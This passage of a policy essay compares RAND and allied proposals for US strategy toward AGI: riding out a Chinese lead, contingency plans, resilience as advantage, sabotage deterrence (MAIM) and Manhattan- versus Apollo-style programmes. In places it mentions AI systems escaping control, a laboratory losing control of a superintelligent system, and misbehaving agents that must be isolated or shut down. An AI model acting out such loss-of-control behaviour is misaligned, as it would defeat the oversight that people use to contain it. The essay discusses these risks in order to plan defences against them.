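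Rideout is best suited to this future. An American sprint might have shortened or reversed the gap, but would have brought little lasting gain. The main danger is that China, knowing its lead was temporary, would act during the seven months. The counters would therefore have to be ready in weeks, and preparing the teams in advance would matter more than the quality of the first counter.

Suppose that China's AGI can improve itself, so that Chinese capabilities double every three months while American ones double every year. China would be eight times ahead after one year and 64 times ahead after two. If the United States took six months to develop a counter to a Chinese weapon, the weapon would have improved fourfold by then. Hardened data centres would survive, but the work done in them would matter less and less. American nuclear weapons might prevent an invasion, as Fearon argues, without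 preventing China from dominating the world economy or rewriting the rules of trade.

The critic's strongest objection concerns this second future. If AGI gives its first owner a growing advantage, a country that merely survives the transition may only delay becoming irrelevant. Nuclear weapons are a poor guide because AGI could help design better AGI, while a warhead can't be used to design a better warhead.

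According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report*, Frelinger and Mueller argue that such an outcome is less likely than believers in a race assume. The benefits of AGI may spread gradually, organisations may take a long time to use it well, and fast followers may catch up. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead would last, and they fit what Horowitz and Fearon found about earlier military technologies. But they don't help if the lead does last. Past innovations spread slowly partly because people had to adapt to them, and a self-improving AGI might do much of that work itself.

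Under Rideout, US companies would keep developing AI as fast as they otherwise would, because Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. The US would give up only whatever extra chance of being first a crash programme would bring. Suppose, as in the discussion of Two Moonshots, that such a programme would cut the chance of China getting AGI first by 15 percentage points and raise the chance of a catastrophe by two points. Suppose also that coming second would do 100 units of harm if the first mover's advantage lasts and none if it does not, and that a catastrophe would do 300. The programme is then worthwhile only if the chance of a lasting advantage is above 40 per cent, so someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent should prefer Rideout.

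The objection is therefore strong but conditional. Officials could make the strategy safer by choosing a warning sign in advance, such as leading laboratories steadily widening their lead once AI does most of their research. If that happened, the case for riding out the transition would weaken, and officials would have to reconsider how much effort to put into staying ahead.

### Plans written before the crisis

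Rideout would protect the country during the transition to AGI. Predd has argued separately for contingency plans, which tell officials what to do when a particular event occurs. He did so in his 2025 working paper "Riding the Coming Wave" and, with Matan Chorev, in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. According to RAND's summary, the second warns that events could force US leaders to make decisions this decade, and perhaps during the current presidential term. Chorev and Predd think leaders should be ready to adapt their strategies whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

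These plans are meant to shorten the delay between an event and a sensible response. If a company claimed to have built AGI, officials without a plan would have to find experts, negotiate access to the model, work out which laws applied and decide who was in charge, all while other governments reacted. With a plan, they could have done most of this beforehand. Participants in the exercises wanted playbooks of this kind, for example for shutting down dangerous robots.

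Planning is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if an incident is unlikely. Suppose a plan costs $10 million to write, test and keep up to date, and would reduce the damage from a $10 billion incident by 5 per cent, or $500 million. It pays for itself if there is more than a 2 per cent chance of the incident happening while the plan is in use. Equipment changes the calculation, because emergency off switches in millions of machines would cost far more than a document that explains who may use them.

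A contingency plan helps only if the real crisis is enough like the imagined one. Officials can improve the odds by planning for needs that many crises share, such as testing an unfamiliar model or contacting Beijing. They also need to rehearse the plan, because it is of little use to people who don't know it exists. American officials had a written pandemic playbook before Covid-19, but the response was still confused.

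RAND researchers have suggested something similar for Europe, starting with a rapid report on AGI. Negele and colleagues want it presented to the European Council, where the heads of the member states meet, at a dedicated event, ideally within six months of being commissioned. They want senior politicians to support the work so that it moves quickly through the EU's institutions. The deadline makes sense if AGI may be near, although six months is a short time to persuade 27 governments to agree on expensive measures.

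### Resilience as a source of advantage

Jackson, writing in July 2026, argues that resilience could also help a country win, though debates about AI usually treat it as a sacrifice made for safety. He builds on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complicated and tightly connected, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are now putting AI agents into systems of this sort. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five firms already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

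Jackson argues that if "normal" AI accidents become common, what matters is the benefit a country accumulates over many years, minus the damage. Being first to AGI only gives it a head start. He compares the race to a sprint followed by a marathon, in which each runner carries stones that represent the harm from AI accidents and misuse.

His four scenarios all assume that AI brings large benefits, but differ in how much damage it does, which he describes as fire. In the mildest scenario, there are occasional small fires that rarely spread. In the next, larger fires offset most of the benefits. In the third, the damage from wildfires slightly exceeds the benefits, and in the worst, the damage from a firestorm far exceeds them, though humanity survives.

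Jackson illustrates the two middle scenarios with a runner-up that gets AI later than the winner but has 5 per cent lower costs. Suppose AI is worth 100 units a year to each country and accidents cost the winner 90 and the runner-up 85.5. The winner gains 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5. If the runner-up starts three years late, its total gain overtakes the winner's a little less than ten years after the winner began.

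The result depends heavily on costs being close to benefits. If accidents cost the winner only 20 units, the runner-up's advantage shrinks to one unit a year, and the runner-up would take 243 years to overtake. In the wildfire scenario, being 5 per cent better at limiting damage turns a loss into a gain only if the winner's costs exceed its benefits by no more than about 5 per cent. Jackson recognises that resilience matters less when damage is small, and he says his figures are only illustrative.

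Jackson's example also leaves out damage that crosses borders before the runner-up has AI of its own. If the winner's accidents did 10 units of damage a year to the runner-up during the three-year wait, overtaking would take more than 16 years instead of ten. The example also assumes that both countries get the same benefits. If the winner used AGI to build better AGI, its benefits would grow, and the runner-up's slightly lower accident losses would not make up for that. Jackson's case, like Frelinger and Mueller's, is therefore weakest if AGI can be used to build better AGI.

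Jackson's argument is stronger for countries that are not trying to build AGI. They do not have to recover the enormous cost of racing to build it, can learn from the leaders' mistakes, and may suffer from other countries' accidents whether they use AI or not. Yet he finds that national AI strategies seldom treat managing risk as a way to compete. The US AI Action Plan emphasises speed, while the Chinese and European documents discuss risk management without presenting it as an advantage over other countries.

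Most of the measures Jackson recommends concern how people use AI rather than how developers build it. Individuals could keep some money in an account that no AI agent can reach. A company could limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake does not lead to thousands of deliveries. Power and water companies could keep the ability to run their systems by hand. Data centre operators could develop ways to stop one customer's misbehaving AI without shutting down everyone else's. This would have eased the dilemma of participants in Robot Insurgency who wanted to isolate data centres. Jackson also suggests a public reporting system for AI misbehaviour, modelled on the post-2001 campaign that asked Americans to report suspected terrorism.

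Jackson does not estimate the total cost. Many of the measures are cheap, but fallback systems are expensive because companies automate partly to cut the staff and equipment that a fallback requires. A company also has a weak incentive to protect itself if its partners do not. If ten connected firms each had an independent 5 per cent chance a year of an accident that harmed all of them, the chance of at least one accident a year would be about 40 per cent. If one firm cut its own risk to 1 per cent, that chance would fall only to about 38 per cent, but if all ten did so, it would fall to about 10 per cent. Jackson notes the same problem in protecting infrastructure after 2001, and suggests that businesses work together or that governments take the lead.

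### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known rival to these proposals is mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, the threat to sabotage any bid to dominate AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) as part of a plan that also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically destroying data centres, and its targets would include projects whose owners might lose control of them.

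Mazarr calls the idea compelling but thinks it would make war more likely. He doubts that either country could hit enough targets or know when to attack, and he argues that the threat would not deter a country determined to race. That country would have a reason to go faster, because it could use superintelligence to stop the attack if it got there first. Each government would also watch the other's projects, constantly afraid of missing the critical moment.

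He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence because it relies on striking first, which the prospect of retaliation made pointless. A government that believed in MAIM would have to act before it was certain, because it could do little afterwards.

Mazarr's objection about targets applies most strongly to bombing. A cyberattack that corrupted one important training run would not require hundreds of strikes, and might do little to provoke a war if nobody could prove who was responsible. But the attack would probably only delay the project, and a secret attack deters nobody unless the victim suspects who did it. Hendrycks and colleagues need sabotage that is mild enough not to start a war but harmful enough that states fear it, and it isn't clear that any one form of sabotage meets both conditions.

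Mazarr suggests an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and above all make its AI projects and society more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others, so there would be no single moment when a rival had to act or lose everything. He is more worried about a growing series of terrorist attacks and accidents with uncontrolled AI, which sabotage between great powers would do little to prevent.

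Under Mazarr's proposal, an American promise not to attack would forbid the United States from intervening, which MAIM would allow, if a Chinese laboratory were about to lose control of a superintelligent system and refused to stop. Mazarr could add an exception for emergencies, but then each government would have to trust the other not to invent an emergency. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

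### A crash programme

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to racing to and acquiring AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes this recommendation. It also gives a security reason for greater government involvement, citing RAND's earlier finding that, without government help, companies might be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models.

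Matt Chessen, a RAND fellow and former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, responded in April 2025 with *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. Chessen and Martell (2025) accept that the United States should lead in AGI and may need an enormous national programme, but they object to modelling it on the Manhattan Project, a secret military effort to build one weapon. They regard the belief that AGI will be a wonder weapon as dangerous and misguided. They expect AGI to be useful in countless fields, so the country that uses it best would gain most.

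One RAND proposal is an AGI programme modelled on Apollo, which was public and civilian, trained thousands of scientists and engineers, and produced technologies with both civilian and military uses. The AGI programme would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, fund research outside the AI companies' current approach, and invest in safety, security, data and energy. It would also include diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating.

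Chessen and Martell estimate that both historical programmes cost about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today, so money has little bearing on the choice between them. That sum is several times the illustrative cost of hardening American AI under Rideout, but less than private companies already invest. A government programme would therefore add most by paying for things that companies neglect, which supports the Apollo model. It would add much less by spending the same money on an AI model slightly bigger than the companies can build.

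Chessen and Martell make two main arguments against secrecy. First, people will not use a technology they distrust. They point out that nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but still lost public confidence, which they attribute to its association with weapons and to fear of radiation. This example is suggestive, but high construction costs also held nuclear power back. Second, a secret project would concentrate power in a few hands. This creates the danger of a domestic coup, which the list of five problems omits.

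They also warn that China might win a contest of scale. It excels at large construction projects, and they report that it was adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. Export controls slow it down, but it can compensate with larger numbers of older chips. This argument counts against any race to build the most computing power, and an Apollo-style programme would still need a great deal of electricity.

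The name Apollo might reassure Beijing less than intended. The Apollo programme was peaceful, but it was also a race to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and its goal was much clearer than AGI is. Chinese officials would probably judge an American programme by what it built. They might believe in its peaceful purpose if most of the money went to schools, hospitals and power stations, but the name would make little difference if the money went to larger models with military uses.

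### Agreement and conflict among the proposals

These proposals all favour preparing before a crisis, and none relies on the United States winning a single decisive race. Resilience is central to three of them, for different reasons. Frelinger and Mueller want it to discourage attacks, Mazarr also wants it to protect society from terrorists and accidents, and Jackson wants it to make AI more profitable over the long run. The Rideout strategy also fits Cibralic's view that leaders should rule out strategies with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe before they look for national advantage. Predd and colleagues' effort to find common ground depends on the same stability between rivals.

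RAND's papers agree partly because they recommend measures that are hard to oppose. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal strategies and ends with several no-regret steps that any of them could build on. Starting with these steps is sensible, but it leaves the harder choices for later.

Chessen and Martell want AI to spread throughout society as quickly as people can learn to use it. Jackson wants companies and infrastructure operators to limit what agents may do and to keep systems that work without AI. A hospital that followed both recommendations would buy the new software and also pay to keep its old procedures in use, which would reduce the savings that made the software attractive.

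The recommendations also conflict over openness. Mazarr wants the United States to be transparent with China about its intentions, but also to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure. Hiding a data centre protects it from attack, but also stops a rival from checking what it is for. Nuclear powers disclose their policies while hiding their submarines, which worked because a submarine's purpose was never in doubt. The United States could try the same with data centres, but their purpose can be in doubt.

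RAND's researchers also disagree about wonder weapons. In his list, Mitre tells the government to prepare for one, and in his video he urges it to look for routes to one. Chessen and Martell think the idea of a wonder weapon is harmful, and Mazarr doubts that weapons able to disarm a whole country are a great danger. An official could follow all three positions only by preparing defences against such a weapon without trying to build it, which is close to what Frelinger and Mueller recommend.

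### Signs of influence

RAND can more easily show that its ideas reached policymakers than that they changed policy. Good evidence of influence would be an official citing a RAND paper as the reason for a decision, or a government adopting an unusual proposal that RAND had made first. A policy that merely resembles a RAND proposal is weaker evidence, because many organisations were working on the same problems.

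Mitre's testimony shows that RAND had access to the Senate Armed Services Committee. But according to the committee's transcript, Senator Mike Rounds opened the session by saying that the senators had just heard in private from US Cyber Command, the military research agency DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office. If the senators later changed their minds about AI in cyber operations, any of these could have been the cause. Press coverage may not have helped RAND's wider argument. The Washington Times (2025) began its report with the warning about wonder weapons, and a reader who knew only that part might conclude that the United States should race to build one.

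RAND experts also took part in a meeting that the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, held in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. About 80 people attended, including two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Panellists were sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI. The federation published *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* in January 2026. Its policy options include contingency plans and crisis exercises for uncontrolled AI, independent testing of advanced models, and an office to coordinate the government's work on AI risk.

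All of this resembles RAND's advice, and one speaker described AGI as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, much as Mitre had in the Senate six months earlier. But the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so the speaker could have been from RAND, have read Mitre's testimony, or have thought of the comparison independently. The organisers state that the options do not imply endorsement by any participant, so the report does not show that either member of Congress supported them.

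The Federation suggested modelling the coordinating office partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from many agencies. The intelligence centre attributed to Frelinger and Mueller sounds much like it, but their paper appeared three months after the Federation's report, so the published version cannot have been the source. RAND's staff might have raised the idea at the meeting or picked it up there, or both groups might have copied the government's reorganisation after 2001.

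It is also unclear whether RAND's AGI papers have influenced government action. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking of AI and for "trusted partners", which fits RAND's repeated call for the government to evaluate advanced models itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to strengthen the order. According to the proposal, there are no established criteria for choosing these partners, and the Pentagon should appoint federally funded research and development centers to assess the standards for evaluating models. RAND operates four such centers, so it could gain a formal role, but that would result from its status as a contractor and would not show that its AGI papers had shaped the order.
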